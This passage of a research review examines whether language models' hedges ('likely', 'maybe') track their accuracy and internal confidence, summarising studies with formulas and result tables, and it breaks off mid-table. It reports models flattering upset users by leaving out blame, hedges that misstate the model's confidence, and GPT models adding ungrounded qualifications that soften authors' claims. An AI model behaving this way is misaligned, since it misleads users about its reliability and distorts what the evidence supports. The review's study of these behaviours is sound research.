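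The certainty task was rather unfair, though, because every simulated set of predictions was fairly precise. For an event with a probability near one half, the standard deviation ranged from about 7 percentage points in the least certain sets to under 2 in the most certain. A model could reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models for using only a few of the phrases. The results on likelihood are better evidence, although most of the nine models were small.

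### Fitting the numbers to the model

If models don't use hedges as people do, researchers can work out what each hedge means when a particular model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, started with what hedges mean to people. They combined four earlier sources into a table of values for 115 confidence markers, each based on an average of 336 human ratings. "Impossible" is 0, "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99.

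An answer can contain several markers, so they took the average:

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - c_i)$$

Here $q$ is the uncertainty of the answer, $N$ is the number of markers in it, and $c_i$ is the value of each marker. In the human table, "I think" is 0.63 and "likely" is 0.655, so "I think it's likely to rain" has an uncertainty of about 0.36.

Averaging is consistent with experiments in which listeners who heard two probability phrases settled on a value between the two. It works less well when the phrases apply to different parts of an answer, such as the year and the month of an event.

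Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express uncertainty, gave them a list of markers to use, and scored their answers with the human table. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores predicted errors better than guessing. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than right ones.

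The researchers then replaced the human values with ones fitted to the models' own results, a method they call VOCAL. They took 300 questions from each set, recorded which markers appeared in each answer and whether it was right, and chose the values that minimised this loss:

$$L = -\big[z \log \bar{c} + (1 - z)\log(1 - \bar{c})\big]$$

$z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the markers in the answer. The loss is higher when a right answer has a low average or a wrong answer has a high one, so the fitting raises the values of markers that tend to appear in right answers and lowers the others.

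Some markers are too rare to fit this way, so the method also pulls the values of similar markers together. It measures similarity by the short sequences two phrases share. These are presumably sequences of letters, in which case the method will treat "likely" and "unlikely" as similar and push their values together, even though they mean opposite things.

The fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, look startling next to the human ones:

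| Marker | Fitted to GPT-4o | Human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "absolutely certain" | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| "confident" | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| "I think" | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| "almost certain" | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| "very likely" | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| "likely" | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The value of 0 for GPT-4o's "likely" probably doesn't mean that the model was wrong every time it used the word, which would be hard to believe of an able model answering science questions. The published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. The order of the markers is probably more meaningful than the numbers. "Likely" came last among GPT-4o's markers on this question set, below "I think", while people rank "likely" slightly above "I think". Even that difference may not hold on other question sets, given how much the order of markers changed between sets in the study by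 Liu and colleagues.

The fitted values predicted errors better than the human ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.41 to around 0.6. The next table compares VOCAL with the better of two other methods that also need only one answer. Those two methods use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them.

| Questions | Model | Better word-probability method | VOCAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
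| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.627 | 0.645 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o | 0.663 | 0.700 |
| SciQ | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.568 | 0.717 |
| GSM-Hard | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.567 | 0.715 |
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.580 | 0.679 |

VOCAL also performed nearly as well as several methods that sample multiple answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. One such method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and is high when they spread across many groups. Duan and colleagues gave the sampling methods five answers per question and VOCAL one. VOCAL beat all of them for Qwen2.5-72B on SciQ but fell behind several on TriviaQA.

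The comparison favours VOCAL in two ways. It learned from answers already marked right or wrong, which the other methods did not have. It also used answers written under a prompt that asked for hedges, while the others used answers to an ordinary prompt. The models are also old, so the rates for any particular one matter less than the method, which is promising. Hedges that a model produces on request contain information about its errors, but a reader who gives the words their usual meanings will miss much of it.

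Hedges can be well calibrated and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. After a further correction, VOCAL's expected calibration error for GPT-4o on GSM8K fell to an almost perfect 0.005, but its AUROC was only around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

### Hedges in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A model has far more room to express doubt in the trace than in a short final answer. For example, the trace might read "maybe it's 12, but let me check" while the final answer is just "12".

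In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) searched for hedges in the reasoning traces of seven models, including gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered multiple-choice questions on science, logic and other subjects. About a quarter of the 5,455 traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those traces led to correct answers. The published results imply that about 75% of the other traces did.

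Answers that followed a hedged trace were therefore about six times as likely to be wrong as the others. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged final answers were only 1.6 times as likely to be wrong as unhedged ones. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 answers marked wrong after hedge-free traces and blamed 46 of them on faulty marking or ambiguous questions, which raised their accuracy estimate for these traces from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they didn't check the answers marked right, some of which may have been wrong, and the hedged traces must have had faulty marking too, so 96.1% is the fairer figure to compare.

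The share of traces without a hedge also ranged from 53.3% for Claude to 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini produced only seven such traces, and three of their answers were marked wrong. Part of the difference arises because Claude, Grok and Gemini provided summaries of their reasoning, not the full text, and a summary can leave hedges out.

For traces that do contain hedges, Pandey and colleagues also count signs of checking, such as "verify" or "let me check":

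$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h}{v + 1}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hedges and $v$ is the number of checking phrases. A trace with six hedges and one check scores 3, while one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model has followed it up. The researchers compared this ratio with other signals on the same answers:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Length of the trace | 0.70 |
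| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 0.74 |
| Percentage stated by the model on request | 0.75 |
| Ratio of hedges to checks | 0.75 |
| Ratio and stated percentage combined | 0.79 |

The ratio does as well as asking the model for a percentage, and combining the two does better than either alone. The score for length matters because longer traces have more room for hedges. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that length alone was about as useful as stated confidence. A raw count of hedges might therefore measure little more than the length of the trace.

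Other studies suggest that length does not fully explain the link between hedging and errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports hedges per 1,000 characters and controls for trace length and for differences between models and between problems. This is a strict test because it removes the effect of hard problems, which tend to attract both hedges and errors. In the H-ARC puzzles, wrong attempts still had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. In a second task, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

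*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) adjusted for length too, and found that "alternatively" and "however" were more frequent in wrong responses from reasoning models. Both words can mark a change of direction, but neither is a hedge. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the strongest signs of a wrong answer were words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard". A standard list of academic hedges would not include most of these words.

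*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that "might", "could" and "think" were more common in incorrect reasoning. It suggests that the model may use hedges as filler when it has no good argument, or that the hedges may reflect the model's lower certainty. Either would produce the same pattern, so a link between hedges and errors can't show which explanation is right.

Hedges in traces seem to predict errors better than hedges in final answers, but the evidence comes from separate studies. The two main studies both include gpt-oss-120b. Sadi and colleagues found that the model hedged only 20% of its wrong final answers. Even if it had never hedged a correct one, the presence of a hedge would have predicted errors with an AUROC of at most 0.60. In its traces, the ratio of hedges to checks predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.81.

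However, the questions were different, and Sadi and colleagues ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting. The ratio also gets some of its power from the checking phrases. A direct test would count the same hedges in the trace and in the final answer to each question. It would also show how often a model expresses doubt in the trace but leaves it out of the answer.

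## Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

A model's hedges match its own confidence only loosely. Most models answer plain factual questions firmly, even when they would give a different answer on another try. When told to hedge if unsure, they hedge more, but often on answers they give consistently. Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so the measured match also depends on how they estimate it.

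### Estimating internal confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every token they might write next. The simplest estimate of confidence multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If "1883" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

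$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $t_i$ is the $i$-th of its $n$ tokens, and $t_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers look less certain than short ones. One version in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) therefore divides the total by $n$.

Token probabilities reflect both uncertainty about the facts and the choice of wording. Even when a model is confident of a date, it divides its probability among phrasings such as "1883", "in 1883" and "It opened in 1883", so each wording can have a low probability. Conversely, a model may be confident about each token but unsure about the meaning of the whole answer, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out. Many commercial services also keep the probabilities private.

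Semantic entropy gets around the wording problem because it groups repeated answers by meaning. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers belong together only if a separate program finds that each implies the other. The entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. With five answers, it runs from 0 when they all agree to 2.32 when they all differ.

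Agreement among repeated samples, the method Yona and colleagues used, is simpler. It takes one particular answer and counts how many of the repeats are consistent with it. Suppose a model answers that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1885, which is wrong, and researchers then ask five more times:

| Five repeats | Agreement with "1885" | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1885 every time | 1.0 | 0 |
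| 1885 three times, 1883 twice | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 1885 twice, 1883 three times | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Five different years, including 1885 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| "I don't know" every time | No year to compare | 0 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the model's sampled answers to a question vary, so it is the same whichever year has the majority. Agreement measures how often those samples match the year the model gave, so it is better for judging the hedge on that answer.

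Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time. Token probabilities could in principle reveal one, because a model might write 1885 in all five repeats while giving it a fairly low probability. Semantic entropy also counts a model as perfectly certain if it always answers that it doesn't know. Both sampling methods depend on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen, because repeats vary less when it is low. Both also require a lot of computation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found semantic uncertainty the most robust of the signals it tested but lists the computation needed for repeated sampling as a limitation.

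Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call errors that a model is truly confident about "honest mistakes", but many errors aren't of this kind. The paper cites earlier results in which semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. The unelicited hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied scored 0.56. The questions were different, but a gap that large suggests that models have information about their own errors that their wording doesn't reflect.

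Whether a model's hedges appear to match its confidence can depend on how that confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* applied several estimates to the same reasoning traces. The correlation between a trace's decisiveness and the model's confidence was 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with one based on repeated samples. The higher correlation may partly reflect wording. Many different words can follow a phrase like "wait, let me check", so the model spreads its probability over many tokens however confident it is in the answer.

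### Scoring an answer for faithfulness

On the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues, an answer scores lower the further its decisiveness is from the model's confidence. Suppose a model writes "The Brooklyn Bridge probably opened in 1883" and a judge model puts the decisiveness at 0.70. The researchers ask the question 20 more times, and 9 of the new answers give another year, so the confidence is 11/20, or 0.55. The faithfulness of the answer is:

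$$1 - |0.70 - 0.55| = 0.85$$

Without "probably", the decisiveness would be about 1 and the faithfulness would fall to 0.55.

The answer then goes into a band with other answers whose confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6. The model's overall score, called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), is the plain average over the ten bands:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

where $\bar{F}_b$ is the average faithfulness in band $b$. A model that always answers firmly is exactly as faithful in each band as it is confident there, which is why it scores about 0.5.

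Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, but some wording that ignores confidence would score much higher. A model that attached the same "maybe" to every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. One that picked its decisiveness at random from the whole scale would score about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from hedging everything a bit more, without matching the hedges to the model's confidence.

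The 2024 paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Gemini models, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and wrote no hedges, though the prompt limited answers to one sentence. When prompts asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure facts. These hedged scores are also uncertain. When *MetaFaith* checked the original method of scoring decisiveness on 300 hedged answers, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for a revised version.

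*MetaFaith* used the revised version to test 16 models on ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. Even the higher scores were below the 0.75 that a model can get by always saying "maybe". *MetaFaith* also compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets, and the correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. So some models hedged more when asked, but they didn't reliably hedge more on the datasets where they were less sure.

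The ten bands cause a different problem when a model's confidence covers only part of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to hedge faithfully, notes that empty bands count as 0.5. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence ranged from 0.6 to 1 would score 1 in four bands and 0.5 in the other six, for an average of 0.7. The paper's revised measure, cMFG*, averages only over the range the model uses.

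The revised measure is fairer to such a model, but it is also more lenient toward one that never hedges. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.8. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91 on olympiad mathematics, with an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average confidence of 0.94. Both were high nearly all the time, so the score is little evidence that the model can adjust its wording when its confidence changes.

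The same study gives more recent scores for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. They averaged 0.66 and 0.67 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples, and between 0.73 and 0.78 with the other confidence estimates. These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 ones because they use the revised measure and cover whole reasoning traces.

The study also compares models before and after training on reasoning traces. After training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote far more hesitation and self-correction, and its average decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. The available estimates of its confidence didn't fall, and the one based on its internal activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Some of the hesitant language may only mark a step in the work, as "let me check" often does, but a reader who took it as doubt would be misled.

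### A private meaning for "perhaps"

All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. A model might use "perhaps" differently, for example whenever its confidence is around 0.85. People would misread the word, but anyone who knew this pattern could still use it to estimate the model's confidence.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). For each epistemic marker, they calculated its marker internal confidence, or MIC:

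$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E}\text{conf}(s)$$

Here $S_E$ is the set of sentences in which one model uses the marker $E$ on one dataset, and $|S_E|$ is their number. The confidence of a sentence, $\text{conf}(s)$, is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. If "perhaps" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, its MIC is 0.85. MIC resembles the marker confidence that Liu, Zong and colleagues used, but it averages the model's own confidence instead of its accuracy.

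Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so the results don't show how models hedge when nobody asks them to. They counted only markers that a model used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

They then tested whether each marker's MIC stayed accurate on new questions by calculating it on part of a dataset and comparing it with the model's confidence in other sentences that used the marker. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who learned what its "probably" meant on one subject could be off by 26 percentage points on another.

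A small error can also arise when all the markers mean much the same thing, so it isn't necessarily a good sign. Liu and Cohan measured how much the MICs vary within a dataset by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Gemini's markers had an average MIC of 0.85, their standard deviation would be only about 7 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the smallest errors of any model, which this narrow spread could easily explain.

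Liu and Cohan argue that a lack of variety in the models' confidence doesn't explain the narrow spread, since individual confidences generally ranged from 0 to 1. But the range is weak evidence of variety, because a model could be almost certain of 95% of its sentences and unsure of the rest. Its confidence would then cover the full range but leave little variation for its markers to reflect.

The most encouraging result is the rank correlation, which measures how well a model's markers keep their order from one dataset to another. It was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but much of that agreement came from unhedged sentences, as the last column shows.

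| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread of MICs | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

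A simple case explains the drop. Suppose a model uses only "probably" and "possibly", and their order by confidence reverses between two datasets, so their rank correlation is −1. If unhedged sentences have the highest confidence in both datasets, adding them as a third marker raises the correlation to 0.5, although the model is no more consistent about the two hedges.

For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is a fairly steady sign of lower confidence, but the choice of hedge doesn't reliably show how much lower. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, since its ranking stayed stable without the unhedged sentences. For eight of the 13 models, the MICs also correlated with accuracy on the dataset at 0.6 or higher, so the same word tended to accompany higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. These results are evidence against a stable private vocabulary of hedges, though models may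 still have a crude one with two levels, hedged and unhedged.

### Confidence stated as a number

Hedge words might fail to match a model's confidence because they are vague. If so, numbers should match it better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Most tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. For these, the researchers converted the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each option before choosing, into probabilities.

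The average correlation between the stated score and the probability of the chosen answer was 0.135. At that level, either one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

The correlation between stated confidence and probability was much higher, at 0.48, when Zhang and colleagues averaged the results for each combination of task, model and prompt. Part of this correlation came from pooling two types of model. Instruction-tuned models had higher probabilities than base models and also stated higher confidence, which creates a correlation even if neither type matches its stated confidence to its probabilities. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and practically zero among instruction-tuned models.

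Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", meaning that information is lost between the model's internal state and its words. If a model rates almost every answer 9 or 10, the ratings can't distinguish its more confident answers from its less confident ones. In instruction-tuned models, stated scores often clustered near the top of the scale and probabilities clustered near 1. This lack of variation partly explains the low correlations, which don't mean that the two numbers were usually far apart.

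Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt also made the models state higher confidence, and it weakened the link between their stated confidence and their probabilities. Instructing the models to report those probabilities didn't significantly help.

In two other tasks, the models wrote their own answers, and the researchers compared the scores with semantic entropy. The two usually matched more closely for instruction-tuned models than for base models, and they matched more closely for trivia questions than for questions about a conversation. So the weak result for fixed answers may not hold for every kind of question.

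Stated confidence can still be useful. In a small experiment, gpt-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and the researchers combined the answers by vote. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 75.3% when the model used one of three phrases ("very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain") and to 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10. Numbers seem to preserve more information than a few fixed phrases, but the experiment tested only one small model, and a typical user sees only one answer.

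### Whether models know what the words mean

Another possible reason for the mismatch is that models haven't learned when words like "may" are appropriate. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with short stories that contain all the relevant evidence. In one, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy *must* be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but *may* be there if it rules out only red. Eight open models had to choose the right word.

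| Model | Right answers | Both versions of a story right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

The last column is more informative because a model that always chose "must" would get half the answers right but never both versions of a story. Qwen2 7B came very close to that pattern. Across the models, accuracy was higher when the right word was "must" than when it was "may", so they were more likely to overstate a conclusion than to understate it.

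In a harder test, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where one character moves an object without another character seeing. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%. No model got all eight statements about a story right more than 5.6% of the time. The test is weaker evidence about vocabulary, because a model that misidentifies who saw what will choose the wrong verb even if it otherwise uses all three verbs correctly.

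Li and colleagues conclude that gaps in this knowledge may help explain unreliable hedging. That is plausible for the small models but less so for the large ones, since even the 2024 versions tested, which are now old, chose well between "may" and "must". A model can also use "may" correctly when a story gives incomplete evidence and still fail to use it when its own answers are unstable. The story's evidence is in the text, but to hedge its own answer faithfully, the model has to draw on its internal state.

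### A direction that controls verbal uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the source of uncertain wording inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for questions that the model answered with a lot of expressed doubt, then subtracted the average for questions that it answered with very little. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that runs from sounding certain to sounding uncertain.

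To test whether the direction affects the wording, they added it to the activations while the model was answering:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

Here $h$ is the activations at a layer, $r$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the change. A positive $\alpha$ made the answers sound less certain, and a negative one made them sound more certain. A direction calculated from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the wording, but it doesn't establish what normally sets the level of doubt in an answer.

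The expressed doubt correlated only moderately with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. The PopQA figure probably understates the match, because Llama declined to answer 43% of the questions. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has zero semantic entropy, so admitting ignorance counts as a mismatch.

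Expressed doubt also contained some information that semantic entropy did not. On PopQA, it predicted Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy. The doubt scores included refusals and were averaged over several answers to each question, so a single hedge would be less informative.

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make the wording follow semantic entropy more closely. For Llama, the average correlation between the two rose from 0.34 to 0.55, and confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all responses. About two thirds of that drop came from wrong answers turning into refusals, and the rest came from wrong answers gaining a hedge. The model also refused some questions it had previously answered correctly, and its share of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

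## Do models hedge to avoid criticism?

Some models write more cautiously when a prompt suggests the text will be criticized, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Recent GPT models add many unsupported qualifications when asked to prepare a text for critical reviewers. But they also add many when the request mentions only accuracy, and part of that caution is justified. Claude Opus 5.5 adds far fewer under most of the same prompts, so not all models do this.

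### What would show a social shield

A social shield is a hedge that protects the writer from blame or avoids giving offence, instead of expressing doubt. To detect one, researchers need to keep the evidence fixed and change only the social situation, such as the audience, the sensitivity of the topic or the expected criticism. If the hedging also changes, doubt about the facts can't fully explain it.

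Suppose a model summarises the same drug trial twice. It writes "The drug lowered blood pressure" for a colleague's notes and "The drug may have lowered blood pressure" for a hostile committee. The trial is the same, so the "may" must come from the change of reader.

Poor calibration alone doesn't show that models hedge to avoid criticism. A model that hedges its right answers and states its wrong ones firmly may instead have copied the habits of its training texts, or may have poor information about its own errors. Vague wording, such as the performed hesitancy that Bakhshi counted, doesn't show what prompted it either.

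Even when hedging does change with the situation, the model may just be following a request for caveats. A model that hedges more for critics may have learned only that texts written for critics contain more hedges. Its behaviour does not show whether it wants to protect itself, so "shield" describes only the circumstances in which hedges appear.

### Blunt requests

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how hedging changes with the way a user asks. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 50 factual questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", and 50 opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. The models received each question in three versions: with nothing added, with an invitation to "share any caveats or nuances", and with a demand for a straight answer with "No maybes,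 no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in each answer from 0 to 4.

| Added to the question | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation to share caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The effect is large, but it is weak evidence that models hedge to avoid criticism. One prompt includes an instruction to add caveats and another includes an instruction to leave them out, so a model that follows instructions will produce this pattern whether or not it hedges to avoid criticism. A better test would change only the tone, for example from "Could you tell me" to "Tell me".

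In the row with nothing added, the models hedged opinions much more than facts without any instruction to do so. They could have been avoiding offence, but "it depends" may also be the most accurate reply to questions like the one about remote work, which have no single right answer. The experiment didn't measure accuracy. A human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini for only 67 of 100 sampled answers.

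In one case, Claude Haiku complied with a demand to answer without qualifiers and wrote that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

### Political sides and languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared hedging on opposite sides of the same issue. Eleven models wrote passages for and against positions on 14 political topics, in 16 languages. A judge model rated how heavily each passage was hedged on a 1-to-5 scale. Passages arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher on average than passages arguing for it, and their average was higher in every language.

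This pattern would be consistent with hedging to avoid criticism if opposing something like "gender policies" attracts more criticism than supporting it. However, the two sides of an issue don't always have equally good evidence. Some of the topics, such as "medical services", are also strange things to oppose, and a model might hedge because it has few good arguments against them.

If models hedge to avoid criticism, the gaps should also be largest on the most sensitive topics. The judge separately graded whether a model had helped both sides equally, and the models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Those are sensitive subjects, but religion, which can cause just as much offence, isn't among the three. The grade also covers more than hedging, so it doesn't settle whether models hedge to avoid criticism.

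Amayuelas and colleagues mainly found that the prompt's language influenced the position of models' neutral passages more than the choice of model did. They measured position by where a passage fell between the model's own arguments for and against. A model could take different positions in Thai and English but hedge equally in both, so this isn't evidence that hedging depends on the language.

### Upset users

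Emotional context provides a cleaner test, because researchers can change the information a model has about a user's mood without changing the question. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, posts from two Reddit forums. In one forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and in the other they share unpopular opinions.

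The models responded to each post both as a stranger's and as the user's own message. Claude left the blame out of its reply to the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had blamed the stranger, and Llama 3.3 did so in 46.3%. It was much rarer for a model to blame the user but not the stranger. The prompts may explain some of this difference, because the one about a stranger explicitly asked for comments or an evaluation, while the one from the user contained only the post.

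The researchers then added information about the user's recent mood to the second prompt and changed nothing else. On average across the models, the share of cases with missing blame rose by 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed user and 7.8 for a joyful one. The rise for joyful users is hard to explain if models are only protecting vulnerable people.

In 35 of 49 combinations of model and user emotion, replies contained significantly more hedges per sentence than when the model didn't know the user's mood. But boosters, which add emphasis, also increased in 42 of the 49. This looks more like a warmer conversational style than a general reluctance to commit. The models also hedged more when they disagreed with a user than when they agreed, as politeness theory predicts a tactful person would.

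Models can also avoid giving offence by not taking a side. GPT-4o disagreed with about 38 of the unpopular opinions when it treated them as a stranger's. When the prompt described the user as angry, the share of those 38 or so on which it took no side rose by 63 percentage points. Such replies can avoid the issue with hardly any hedging, as in "Online discussions can become heated".

Since the posts stayed the same, these results are good evidence that models soften their replies for social reasons. But the results concern the user's feelings and don't show that models hedge to protect themselves from blame.

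### Defensive writing in GPT models

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models hedge to avoid criticism. The researchers had noticed that recent GPT models weaken authors' claims when revising research papers, and they tested two explanations. The models might be correcting overstated claims, or they might be writing as if a reviewer will object.

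The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release. Twelve models rewrote them: eight GPT versions, two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. For each rewrite, the model received only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from. The researchers told the models that the paper was going to a top conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review".

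The researchers then counted ungrounded qualifications, which are limits or doubts without support in the material the writer was given. They looked for three kinds:

- **Statements about what the results don't show**, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish" a broader conclusion
- **Doubts that the source doesn't raise**, such as a possible difference in training costs
- **Vague restrictions**, such as "in the evaluated settings"

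Many of these take back a claim without using the usual hedge words, such as "may" or "perhaps". One example is "The results do not establish general applicability".

DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled each sentence without knowing who had written it. To check the labels, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The labelling model flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences. The rate is:

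$$R_U = 100 \times \frac{\text{sentences with an ungrounded qualification}}{\text{words}}$$

The researchers also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. A softened claim is weaker or narrower than the original, and a retracted claim is explicitly denied or described as unproven in the rewrite. The table gives the results for the authors and seven of the models.

| Writer | $R_U$, result paragraphs | $R_U$, discussion paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
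| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

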